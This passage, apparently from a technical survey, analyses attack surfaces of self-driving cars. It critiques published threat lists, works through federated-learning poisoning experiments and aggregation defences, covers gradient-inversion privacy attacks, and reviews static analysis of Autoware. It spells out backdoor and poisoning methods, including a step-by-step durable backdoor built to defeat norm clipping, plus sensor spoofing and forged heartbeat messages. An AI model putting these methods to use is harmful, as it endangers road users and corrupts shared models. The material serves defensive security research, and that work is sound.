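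Some of the 42 are oddly classified. Wong Paz's group lists "sensor fusion conflict" under information disclosure and describes it as mismatched sensor data that confuses the perception system. Such a conflict does not disclose information. It is tampering if an attacker has altered one sensor's data, or a fault if the sensors disagree because one is dirty. For this threat, the group sensibly recommends checking the sensors against each other and giving each a trust score. But its general advice for information disclosure is encryption, access control and audit logs, which would not resolve the conflict.

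They also classify flooding the modem with traffic as tampering in their table, although their text gives it as an example of denial of service. They list an overlong message that lets an attacker take over the modem as tampering too, though its main effect is elevation of privilege. Snow, rain and fog also appear as tampering, with heated sensors as one remedy, although the group concedes that these conditions are not malicious. A car has to cope with snow, but counting it as an attack overstates the attack surface.

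An analyst who applies STRIDE only to connections between components will miss false signals sent to a sensor from outside the car. Wong Paz and colleagues recommend authenticating messages inside the car and signing each one so that the receiver can detect changes. These checks do not stop an attacker by the road from sending laser pulses that imitate echoes from a car ahead. The lidar measures the false echoes as it would real ones and signs its message correctly, so the driving computer verifies the signature and accepts a car that does not exist. Wong Paz and colleagues cover this entry point separately, under "tampering with the environment", where they recommend using several sensors.

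The group also ranks its threats with DREAD, which averages five scores: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The modem takeover gets 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, which average 3.2, but the printed result is 2.6. The error moves it from the middle of the ranking to near the bottom. The scores themselves are also debatable, since manipulating the steering gets 3 for damage while a breach of cloud data gets 4. All the averages lie between 2.4 and 3.8, so changing one score by one point can move a threat past many others. The references are another reason for caution, because one has no title and another has a link that ends in the placeholder "abcdef".

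### Layers and data flows

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) organises its list by layer of the driving software instead of by kind of attack. The seven layers are the driver interface, control, decision-making, knowledge processing (which combines data from the sensors and other sources), perception, communication, and a coordinator that monitors the rest. The paper gives an attack surface, an impact and a mitigation for each. It places manipulated sensor fusion under knowledge processing, which fits far better than information disclosure, and lists the impact as a distorted picture of the surroundings.

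The "attack surface" column lists techniques, such as command injection and data poisoning, more often than places where an attacker gets in. It includes the injection of a steering command, for example, but not how the command would reach the steering. Tsai's group says it tailored the layers to its study of resilience and does not claim that they are universal.

The group's experiments show how hard it can be to assign an attack to a layer. On a small model car, they tampered with the files of YOLOv8, a neural network that detects objects. They counted this as an attack on knowledge processing, although their own definitions place object detection under perception. They caught the tampering with hashes, short codes computed from a file that change whenever the file does, and the car switched to a trusted backup. They report a 100% success rate with checks every one, three or five seconds.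 Hashes are designed to reveal any change, so this result mainly shows that the software ran the check and responded. At 50 km/h, a full-sized car would travel about 70 metres in five seconds, the longest interval between checks.

Mavromatis, Spyridopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity in Motion*, survey what a test facility for connected self-driving vehicles would need. They extend Maple's plan with a "data surface", consisting of the data points that flow between components. Each component produces data, consumes it, or does both. They sort the flows into six domains: inside the vehicle, between vehicles and the roadside, fixed infrastructure, the central cloud, personal devices, and outside businesses such as insurers and fleet operators.

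Tracing data this way reveals effects that a list of components may not show. A car's localisation software uses the position from its satellite receiver, and the car may also send that position in V2X messages to other cars, which use it too. An attacker who falsifies one car's position might therefore mislead a second car that never received the false satellite signal. Someone analysing the second car would find nothing wrong with the radio link, because the message is authentic and comes from a non-malicious sender.

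Mavromatis and colleagues define the attack surface very broadly, as any device, system, software or actor, inside or outside the vehicle, that communicates with one of its components. This definition helps a test facility decide what equipment to buy, but it leaves open which parts of the surface a carmaker is responsible for.

### Five lists compared

The table shows which classes of entry point each list covers. Mavromatis and colleagues reproduce Maple's diagram of the vehicle, so some of their coverage comes from that diagram.

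| Entry points | Maple and colleagues | Wong Paz and colleagues | Tsai and colleagues | Mavromatis and colleagues | Chattopadhyay and Lam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Spoofing ruled out |
| Wireless links | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical ports | Yes | Only as access to the car's computers | No | From Maple's diagram | Workshop connection |
| Maps and positioning | Yes | Yes | Positioning | From Maple's diagram | Yes |
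| Updates and cloud | Yes | Yes | Cloud link | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | Yes | Mentioned, but no row | Outside businesses | Yes |
| Occupants | Controls, phones, USB sticks | Voice commands, fake update prompts | False driver commands | Phones and wearables | Bluetooth devices |

Wireless links are the only class that all five cover without qualification. Coverage of the supply chain is the least consistent. Wong Paz and colleagues include an insider who plants a weakness during manufacturing, and Chattopadhyay and Lam warn of hardware with hidden malicious circuits. Tsai and colleagues mention compromises of the software supply chain in their summary but give them no row in their table. Maple's plan describes a finished car and its surroundings, so it has no obvious place for an attack at the factory.

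The occupants differ from the other classes because they are both an entry point and a possible victim. Maple and colleagues describe an attacker who gets into the car's electronics to turn on a false engine warning, then steals the car when the driver stops in response.

### Where the learned components go

Much of this work grew out of security for connected cars, where the attacker tries to get code or messages into the vehicle's network. Chattopadhyay and Lam follow that approach most strictly. They divide the attack surface into three layers: the car within its physical enclosure, the gateway of communication links, and the outside infrastructure. They argue that the sensors sit inside the enclosure, so spoofing them requires physical intrusion and is not a cyber attack. They also leave attacks that fool neural networks out of scope.

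The argument about the enclosure fails because a sensor has to admit light, radio or sound from outside to work, and an attacker can send the same kinds of signal without touching the car. Chattopadhyay and Lam partly recognise this, since their security objectives include protecting the sensors' data from tampering and they recommend a way to identify false GPS signals.

The omission affects their design. They propose a separate obstacle sensor that can override the rest of the car and stop it, preferably without using AI, because they consider AI's results too uncertain when lives are at stake. The sensor has clear safety benefits, but an attacker who can make it detect a phantom obstacle can stop the car, and no other module can override it.

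Maple and colleagues give the learned components more attention. They name data analysis, which includes object recognition, as one of three parts to protect first, along with communications and sensors. They mention a 3D-printed turtle that an object-recognition model classified as a gun, and warn that a similar error could make a car behave unexpectedly. But they list nine example attacks for the vehicle's wireless communications and only three for data analysis. Their plan has no box for training data or for the computers on which a manufacturer trains its models.

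Wong Paz and colleagues list 42 entries, of which two, poisoned training data and altered road signs, are clearly attacks on machine learning. A third, "machine learning tampering", describes an attacker who uses machine learning to alter data, so it is unclear whether the car's own models are the target. Tsai and colleagues cover attacks on machine learning best. Tampered models, poisoned data and misleading inputs appear in their rows for decision-making, knowledge processing and perception. They recommend hashes as one defence for the layer exposed to poisoning, but if the manufacturer recorded the trusted hash after training, checking it can't reveal that the model learned from poisoned data.

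The lists also separate entry points that training can connect, so an analyst who examines the cameras, the cloud and the update service separately is likely to miss an attack that passes through all three. A manufacturer may collect pictures from its customers' cars, train a new model on them and send it to the whole fleet as an update. Someone who placed altered signs along a road could enter through the cameras of a few cars and affect every car that installs the update. Code signing would not stop this, because the manufacturer signs the new model. The attack may well fail, however, because one stretch of road would supply only a tiny share of the pictures.

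### What a map can establish

A map can show that a design has ignored a whole class of entry point, and an engineer can confirm this without running an attack. It can also show which barriers would block several attack routes at once. Maple and colleagues recommend protecting components that lead to others before isolated ones, and a map that shows these connections supports that decision better than a list of 42 separate threats.

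In a diagram of a vehicle's components, a line between two boxes means that data can pass between them in that type of car. It doesn't establish that the route is open in a particular model, which may filter the data or lack the connection. Chattopadhyay and Lam give the Audi A8 as an example of a car whose wireless equipment sits behind a secure gateway, apart from the internal network. A missing line doesn't prove that there is no connection, because the analyst may not have known about it. Maple and colleagues did their analysis by hand and suggest automating part of it, but someone would still have to identify the components and their interactions.

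The risk from an attack route also changes as the car moves. Maple's group points out that a single assessment is not enough for a vehicle whose surroundings change constantly. For example, a fake hotspot needs an attacker near the car, so a car is more exposed to it in a busy car park than on an empty road.

Some analysts score attacks on vehicles by multiplying the likelihoods of the steps, as Bitton and colleagues did for a company network. The result depends on how finely the analyst divides the path. The Tesla attack, as described above, has five steps, and at 0.7 per step it would have a probability of about 0.17. Maple and colleagues summarise the same attack in seven steps, which would lower the probability to about 0.08 even though the attack is no harder. Analysts can therefore use such scores to compare two paths only if they have divided both equally finely and have evidence for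 the probabilities.

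## Experiments on federated learning: which entry points matter in practice

Analysts who rank attack routes into a car by multiplying likelihoods mostly have to guess the likelihoods. Federated learning is easier to test, because a researcher can simulate the server and all the clients on one machine, corrupt some of the clients and measure the effect on the model. Most of these experiments attack through the client's update, which is also the entry point for most of the techniques in the surveys. Their results differ widely, mainly because researchers disagree about how many clients an attacker could control and how often the server would select them.

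### Five updates, combined in different ways

In model poisoning, the attacker can skip training and send whatever update does the most damage. Suppose a model has two weights and five clients take part in a round, each sending a proposed change to the weights. Four honest clients send (0.3, 0.4), (0.4, 0.3), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), which average to (0.4, 0.4). The attacker sends (−6, −8). The plain average of all five is (−0.88, −1.28), which moves the model in the wrong direction and almost three times as far as the honest average would have moved it.

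Norm clipping, also known as norm-bounding, limits the length of each update. The server chooses a threshold $\tau$ and shrinks any update $u$ that is longer:

$$u \leftarrow u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u \rVert_2}\right)$$

The attacker's update has length $\sqrt{36 + 64} = 10$. Clipping with a threshold of 1 shrinks it to (−0.6, −0.8) and leaves the honest updates unchanged, since they are all shorter than 1. The average becomes (0.20, 0.16), so the model moves in roughly the right direction, but less than half as far as it would without the attacker.

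The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. For the first weight, the values in order are −6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, so the median is 0.4. The median for the second weight is also 0.4. The trimmed mean drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. With $m = 1$, the result is about 0.37 for both weights. The operator has to guess $m$, the number of attackers in the round.

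Krum selects one whole update based on its distance from the others. With $n$ clients and an assumed $f$ attackers, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, here two. The update (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.02, the other honest ones score 0.03, 0.03 and 0.07, and the attacker's scores about 220. Krum therefore uses (0.4, 0.4) and discards the rest. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates. Averaging three gives about (0.37, 0.37).

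A more careful attacker could send (0.35, 0.35). That update is so close to three of the honest ones that it scores 0.01, the lowest of the five, and Krum selects it. The damage is small, since the model moves by 0.35 instead of 0.4. But the attacker's update is the only one applied in that round, and the attacker can try again in the next.

These rules can also exclude honest clients. If the client that sent (0.5, 0.5) were a hospital treating a rare disease, its update would be a mild outlier in every round, and Krum would repeatedly leave it out. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) measured the loss of accuracy without any attack. They divided CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, unevenly among 1,000 simulated clients. The model reached 86.6% accuracy with plain averaging, norm clipping or the trimmed mean, 86.2% with Multi-Krum and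 84.2% with the median, but only 46.9% with Krum.

Krum and Multi-Krum also take more computing time than norm clipping, which measures the size of each update once. They compare every pair of updates, so a round with 5,000 clients needs about 12.5 million comparisons, each covering every weight in the model.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar's group, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, questioned earlier assumptions about how many clients an attacker could control. The leading attacks needed up to 25% of clients, and defences were designed for up to 50%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% is 250 million phones. The group puts a cheap phone at about $25, so buying that many would cost over $6 billion, and the attacker would still have to break into their software. An attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or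 exploit a popular app, but would then have to escape detection and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. The group adds that an attacker with that much access could make money from bank fraud or ransomware.

They combined what an attacker can tamper with, what the attacker knows and how often the attacker acts into eight threat models, and considered only two practical. In the first, the attacker corrupts the data on some devices before training starts and never sees the model. They assumed this attacker could corrupt at most 0.1% of clients. In the second, the attacker breaks into devices, reads the current model whenever the server selects one of them, and writes the update directly. This requires much more access, so they set the limit at 0.01%. In the keyboard example, these limits are a million and 100,000 phones.

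The limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop, rather than from any count of compromised clients. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs a large federated system. That gives them unusual knowledge of such systems, but Google also benefits from the conclusion that defences needing few resources are enough.

The experiments tested attacks on three datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, divided among 34,000 clients, with 50 selected per round for 500 rounds. CIFAR10 had 1,000 clients and Purchase, a set of shopping records, had 5,000, with 25 selected per round in both. The experiments included both existing attacks and new, stronger ones. The new model poisoning attack changes the weights to increase the error, then scales the result so that the server's rule will accept it.

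The paper reports that, with plain averaging, the model "converges with high accuracy" under attack, but its own figures make this hard to accept without qualification. In the introduction, accuracy on FEMNIST falls from 83.4% to 81.4% with data poisoning at 0.1%, and to 73.4% with model poisoning at 0.01%. The results section gives losses of about 5 and 2 points for the same two cases, which reverses their order. The paper also argues that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company, because competitors could gain from it and the company might never notice, so a ten-point loss is serious by the paper's own standard.

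Shejwalkar and colleagues also measure damage in a way that favours plain averaging: they compare the model's best accuracy in any round with and without the attack. In the FEMNIST simulation, 0.01% of clients is about three. The server makes 25,000 selections over the 500 rounds, so it can expect to select a compromised client two or three times, the first time after about 200 rounds. Without clipping, the attacker can multiply the update by a very large number, and they acknowledge that the model then learns nothing more. The best accuracy therefore mostly reflects how far training had progressed before the server first selected a compromised client. An operator who saved a copy of the model after every round could restore a good one, but would have to notice the attack first.

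Their results for robust rules are more convincing. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack within the practical limits reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three datasets. They also ran the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, ten times their own limit. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than five points. They conclude that clipping, which takes hardly more computation than averaging, is enough against attackers who want to make the model generally worse.

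They found that an even simpler defence against data poisoning is to limit how many examples each client may train on. Their strongest data attacks used 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned examples per device, while an honest device held 20 to 50. The limit works because this attacker controls the data but not the app, so the app can count the examples and stop training at the limit. An attacker who has broken into the app can ignore the limit.

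### A hundred phones out of a million

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute most of the protection to sampling, since a server that selects few clients will often select no malicious ones. The following numbers illustrate the effect and do not describe a real system. Suppose a million phones have registered, an attacker controls 1,000 of them (0.1%), and the server selects 100 at random in each round. It selects 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 malicious phones per round on average. The chance that a round contains at least one is

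$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 0.095$$

| Share compromised | Malicious phones expected per round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 20% | 20 | Practically all |

An attacker who controls 20% of the phones has about twenty in every training round and can coordinate them. With 0.1%, the attacker usually has none in a round, and a round that does include one is followed by about ten rounds of honest training. A defence that fails at 20% may therefore be adequate at 0.1%.

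Sampling gives little protection unless the server also limits the size of each update. Under plain averaging, the attacker needs only one compromised phone to be selected, which at 0.1% would take about ten rounds. With clipping, that phone has no more influence than an honest phone whose update is at the clipping threshold.

The calculation also assumes that the server is equally likely to select any phone. If only about 5% of honest phones are available at any time (the figure in Abad and colleagues' survey), an attacker who keeps all 1,000 compromised phones charged and connected competes with about 50,000 honest phones instead of 999,000. The attacker's phones then make up nearly 2% of those available, so the server would select about two per round, and 86% of rounds would contain at least one. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that lost connections affect honest and compromised clients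 equally, but an attacker has a strong incentive to keep compromised clients connected.

### A benchmark in which every client takes part

FLPoison, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang group that surveyed attacks on vehicle sensors), gives much less reassuring results. It tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, with two training algorithms and with data divided evenly or unevenly, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every client takes part in every round, so client sampling offers no protection.

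The table gives their averages. The accuracy columns cover attacks meant to ruin the model, and the last column covers attacks meant to make it give a particular wrong answer, mostly through backdoors. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Rule | Accuracy under attack, MNIST | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
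| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

On MNIST, Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean protected accuracy slightly less well than plain averaging, and they did worst when clients held different kinds of data. With one of the algorithms, Multi-Krum's average accuracy under attack fell from 70.3% with evenly divided data to 46.0% with unevenly divided data, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%. A malicious update is harder to detect when honest updates already differ a lot.

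Norm clipping improved accuracy under attack but barely reduced the success rate of targeted attacks, from 76.7% to 75.6%. A backdoor needs only a small change to make the model respond to the trigger, and clipping lets small changes through. Krum, which did badly on accuracy, cut the success rate to 29.1%.

FLTrust did best in all three columns. Under this rule, the server trains on its own small clean dataset and weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update. In the two-weight example, if the server's update were (0.4, 0.4), the attacker's would point in nearly the opposite direction and get a weight of zero. But the server needs clean data similar to the clients', and companies often choose federated learning because they cannot collect such data.

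Zhang and colleagues criticise Shejwalkar's study for testing only small numbers of malicious clients, which leaves the effect of larger groups unclear. This is accurate, though the small numbers were a deliberate choice. They also write that the study covers only model poisoning, but it tests data poisoning too, and their own comparison table lists it as doing so.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Clipping protects general accuracy when attackers rarely take part in a training round, and Zhang's figures show how much protection remains when they take part in every round. Both results can be right, so operators have to know which situation is closer to their system. The benchmark's averages also give every attack equal weight, including attacks that require knowledge of what honest clients have sent, which a real attacker would seldom have.

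### Backdoors under less tidy conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tried to make the simulation itself more realistic. This is a different group from the Chen group that surveyed attacks in 2022. The 2026 group simulated 100 clients and made between 1% and 10% of those clients malicious. The server selected ten clients per round. Clients held different kinds of data, some had slow devices, and some lost their connection before sending an update. The server used ordinary federated averaging with no defence against poisoning. The researchers tested images, text and tables of records, and compared the results with an idealised version in which clients had similar data and reliable devices.

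Most earlier papers report a backdoor's success rate in the final round. Because that rate can jump from one round to the next, Chen and colleagues instead average it over the last tenth of the rounds and measure how much it varies. They also track accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a backdoor that ruins the model will attract attention.

Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under idealised conditions, but under practical conditions the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, a backdoor that uses unusual inputs still worked consistently, while three others did much worse at every share of malicious clients. On Purchase100, an attack that splits the trigger among several clients often succeeded at one share of malicious clients, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that same share. Several backdoors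 still worked well on photographs and text. Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger.

Chen and colleagues conclude, like Shejwalkar's group, that idealised tests overstate the risk, but the two groups mean very different things by "practical". Chen's range of 1% to 10% malicious clients is 10 to 1,000 times the limits that Shejwalkar's group considered plausible. The simulation had only 100 clients, so it could not test a share below 1%. If ten clients are malicious, about two-thirds of the rounds include at least one of them.

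The preprint's claim that an attack needing five consecutive rounds is almost impossible holds only for a single client. A client with a one-in-ten chance of selection has only a 0.001% chance of taking part in five rounds in a row. But an attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients needs only one of them to be selected in each round, and the chance of that happening five times in a row is about 13%. The preprint leaves out its results for attacks that try to degrade the whole model, so its evidence concerns backdoors only.

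A review of 14 federated learning platforms by Chen's group shows that little of the research on defences has reached practice. Eleven of the platforms list no defence against poisoning. Of the other three, IBM's offers the aggregation rule Krum, while Alibaba's and the academic platform Flower offer Krum and a related rule. The group suggests that most platforms lack defences because these are complex, require more computation and need extra infrastructure.

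### Where sampling protects less

In a federation of ten hospitals, one compromised member supplies a tenth of the average in every round, a thousand times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume for model poisoning on phones. They consider model poisoning impractical among organisations like hospitals and banks too, because these sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and would risk prosecution. That argument is reasonable for a member that cheats deliberately, but less reassuring for an intruder who stays in one member's network for months. They simulated patients or customers who feed bad data to their own hospital or bank, and found hardly any effect even with plain averaging, but they did not simulate such an intruder.

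Fake clients would undermine the cost argument. An attacker who can register a client without owning a phone doesn't have to pay $25 for it. In a system with a million honest phones, 250,000 fake ones would make up 20% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already prevented this, and say that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it adopts federated learning. The reassuring results therefore depend on how well the operator checks registrations.

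Backdoors triggered by rare inputs are harder to dismiss. Honest clients have pictures of ordinary cars, so their training keeps correcting a model that mislabels them. But if the trigger for a backdoor in a text model is a phrase that no honest client has typed, their training doesn't directly correct it. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who studied only general damage to models, acknowledge in an appendix that simple mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

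*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) presents a backdoor designed to survive long periods in which the attacker doesn't get to submit an update. Earlier attackers optimised an update for its immediate effect, and later honest updates gradually erased that effect.

1. The attacker receives the current model and drafts a malicious update.
2. Using only its own data, the attacker simulates several honest clients and the next few rounds of averaging, nine rounds in the case of CIFAR-10.
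3. The attacker measures how well the backdoor works after each simulated round.
4. The attacker adjusts the draft to improve those results, and repeats the simulation with different samples of data.
5. The attacker scales the final version to fit the server's clipping threshold and sends it.

In one test with 100 clients, the attacker sent 100 of the 5,000 updates in the first 500 rounds, one in each of 100 randomly chosen rounds. The server clipped every update. After the attacker stopped, the new backdoor still worked on about 65% of triggered pictures, compared with 25% for the older attack. In a text test, the attacker taught a model to suggest "delicious" after a sentence ending in "pasta from Astoria is". The new attack was less durable in this test, with an average success rate of about 31% after the last malicious update, compared with 11% for the older one.

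The attacker in this experiment supplies 2% of the updates during the attack, whereas Shejwalkar's group allows 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The experiment shows that clipping alone can fail, but not that it would fail at 0.01%. Wen and colleagues designed the attack specifically to defeat clipping, and they report that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median stop it.

Researchers disagree about which aggregation rule companies use. Wen and colleagues write that industrial systems widely use norm clipping, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues write that practical applications use only plain averaging. Both cite the same paper on Apple's system. The disagreement may be partly about labels, because differential privacy usually involves clipping updates before adding noise, so a company may clip for privacy without considering it a defence against poisoning.

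### What the server can learn from an update

Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an attacker could more plausibly control more than 10% of clients through an insider at the company that makes the app. They exclude this case because the insider could probably control the server too. An analysis of the whole attack surface has to include it, because the server receives every update and an update can reveal the data used to compute it.

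The simplest case takes one line of algebra. Suppose the first layer of a model computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from an input $x$, and let $\delta$ be the rate at which the error changes with $z$. The gradients that the client sends are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \delta\, x_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta$$

The server divides the value the client sends for each weight by the value it sends for $b$ and gets the input $x_j$. If a picture has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.4, the client sends 0.08, 0.36 and 0.20 for the weights and 0.40 for $b$. Dividing by 0.40 gives back all three pixels exactly.

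Training on several examples at once makes this harder. Suppose the client averages those gradients with the gradients for a second picture, with pixels 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 0.1. The same division now gives 0.32, 0.74 and 0.50, which is 80% of the first picture plus 20% of the second. But a real layer has many units that blend the pictures in different proportions, which gives the server more equations for separating them.

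For models where no simple division works, an attacker can start with random images and adjust them until their gradients match those the client sent. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) recovered recognisable pictures this way and found that averaging over several images or training steps did not reliably prevent it. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) exactly recovered whole batches of up to about 25 images from the gradients of networks with a particular common structure.

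A batch of 25 is realistic for a phone. In Shejwalkar's FEMNIST simulation, a client has about 20 images and trains in batches of ten. It goes through the images five times before sending an update, so the server receives the total of about ten training steps, not the gradient of any one step. An attack that needs an exact gradient does not directly apply here. Chen and colleagues leave such privacy attacks to future work and suspect that the gap between research and practice may exist there too.

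Secure aggregation keeps individual updates from the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients want to report 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The first and second agree on 7, the first and third on 3, and the second and third on 5. They send

- 0.2 + 7 + 3 = 10.2
- 0.4 − 7 + 5 = −1.6
- 0.5 − 3 − 5 = −7.5

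The random numbers cancel in the sum, leaving 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1. The server can calculate the average but cannot tell what any client reported. Real protocols choose the numbers so that each message looks completely random, and they can recover when a phone drops out halfway.

To reconstruct data, a server now has to work from the combined update of, say, 100 clients with 20 images each, which is like a batch of 2,000. That defeats most attacks by a server that follows the protocol and only looks at what it receives, but it does less against a server that breaks it. If the server's operator controls 99 of the 100 clients, they can subtract those clients' known updates to get the last one. The server can also send out a modified model. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (*Robbing the Fed*, 2021) inserted a layer designed to sort examples into separate weights, which let them read individual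 inputs even from large batches.

A server using secure aggregation can't run Krum in its ordinary form, but it could still enforce clipping if clients proved cryptographically that their hidden updates were within the limit. Seven of the 14 platforms in Chen's review list secure aggregation. Three others list multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption (which allows calculations on encrypted numbers), and either can also hide individual updates from the server. The remaining four list only differential privacy.

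### Predicting a car's path

Most of these experiments use small images or short texts. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates cars that jointly train a model to predict the path a vehicle should follow. The model outputs a series of positions, so flipping a label from "car" to "bird" has no direct equivalent. The paper therefore introduces two attacks designed for numerical outputs.

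FLStealth worsens the shared model's overall performance while keeping the malicious updates similar to honest ones. Of the five attacks of this kind tested, it was the best at getting past the server's defences. The Off-Track Attack is a backdoor that changes the predicted path when a trigger appears in the input, and the common defences tested did not stop it. Experiments with images likewise found that defences cope better with general damage than with a hidden trigger.

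Small errors matter more for a path than for a label. If the model's predicted heading is wrong by two degrees, the car is about a metre off course after 30 metres, which may be enough to leave the lane. Average accuracy would barely change if this error occurred only near one kind of roadside object. However, the experiment measured predicted paths, and a real car has other modules that might reject a path leading off the road.

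A new car costs about a thousand times as much as Shejwalkar's $25 phone, so nobody will buy a tenth of a fleet to poison a model. But an attacker can corrupt the data without owning a car by placing an object at the roadside. The training data would still have to pair that object with the wrong path, which is difficult to arrange if the recorded paths are how people drove past it.

### From a simulation to a deployed system

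A successful simulated attack proves that a defence can fail under the stated conditions, but a failed one proves less because somebody may design a better attack. By 2021, several researchers considered norm clipping sufficient against backdoors when attackers rarely took part in training rounds. Wen's group then found an attack that lasted much longer under the same defence. Researchers usually test defences against published attacks, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and adapt to it.

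These simulations also use substitute data, because companies do not publish what their users type or photograph. Shejwalkar's group divided each FEMNIST writer's characters among ten artificial clients to get a large enough population. The researchers used a parameter to set how much honest clients differ from one another, which strongly affects whether a malicious client stands out.

The share of clients that attackers control affects the results more than almost anything else, but simulations cannot determine it. The estimates in these studies range from 0.01% to 50%. The scarcity of reports of poisoned production systems is weak evidence of safety. As Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without an attacker.

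Operators can get some of the missing numbers by counting how often each device takes part, how many registrations fail a check that the device is genuine, and how many updates reach the clipping threshold. An engineer could use the participation counts to redo the calculation for a million phones without assuming that every phone is equally likely to be selected. If a small group of devices supplied a large share of the updates, the operator could limit how often the server selects each of them, though this would slow rounds when few other phones are online.

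## Code and model analysis of open-source driving software

Anyone can download the code of several self-driving systems. The code shows which programs exchange data, so an analyst can look up connections that someone mapping a vehicle by hand has to assume. Most of this research uses Autoware, from the Autoware Foundation, or Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, both of which cover the whole driving stack.

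Autoware and Apollo also both consist of many separate programs that communicate by publish-subscribe. For example, the localisation program publishes the car's position under a named topic, and every program subscribed to that topic receives it. Autoware uses the ROS 2 framework for this, and Apollo uses its own framework, Cyber RT.

### From conditions in code to paths

*LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) starts with static analysis of a February 2026 copy of Autoware. Static analysis examines code without running it.

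1. They listed Autoware's packages (bundles of related code) and the topics that each one subscribes to or publishes.
2. They used the compiler Clang, with Autoware's own build settings, to find the conditions at which the code chooses between actions.
3. They read the launch and configuration files to see which programs run together.
4. They used classifiers to mark the conditions that matter for safety, such as when to stop or yield, and those that check a value.
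5. They linked the topics coming into each package to the safety-relevant topics going out.

| What they found | Count |
|---|---|
| Packages | 185 |
| Source files | 1,857 |
| Subscriptions | 248 |
| Publishers | 500 |
| Services (which answer requests from other programs) | 38 |
| Places where a parameter can be set | 1,816 |
| Conditions | 2,749 |
| Candidates for safety-relevant decisions | 1,375 |
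| Checks on values | 2,274 |
| Package-level paths from an input to a safety-relevant output | 482 |

Of the 1,375 candidates, 1,161 are in planning, 203 are in control, and 11 are elsewhere. Perception may still be unsafe despite the low count. A planner's code contains explicit conditions for when to yield, but when a neural network fails to detect a pedestrian, the mistake comes from its weights and doesn't correspond to any condition in the code. The study also excludes attacks that fool neural networks.

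One of the listed paths starts at the topic `input/external_emergency_stop_heartbeat`, passes through the package `vehicle_cmd_gate` and ends at `output/vehicle_cmd_emergency`. A heartbeat is a message a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. The gate controls which commands reach the vehicle. An attacker who blocked the heartbeat might cause a needless emergency stop, and one who forged it might hide the loss of a real emergency-stop link.

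The analysis does not establish that either attack would work. It connects the two topics because the same package handles both, but it does not trace the data through every function in between, so it can pair an input with an output that the input never affects. Haque and colleagues warn that the paths they identify help reviewers set priorities but do not prove that an attacker can reach the steering or brakes.

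The attack paths also start inside the car, since Haque and colleagues assume an attacker who can already influence a topic, for instance by joining the car's network or taking over another program. Unless the operator enforces a security policy, ROS 2 may accept unknown programs, so an intruder on the network could publish a false heartbeat without stealing a password. Getting onto the network can be the harder part, as it was in the Tencent attack on Tesla cars.

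### A steering angle that is not a number

Of the 2,274 checks, 1,789 compare a value with a limit. Only 22 test whether a message is late or out of date, and six test whether a number is valid at all. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026), a follow-up on the same software, gives an example of why validity checks matter.

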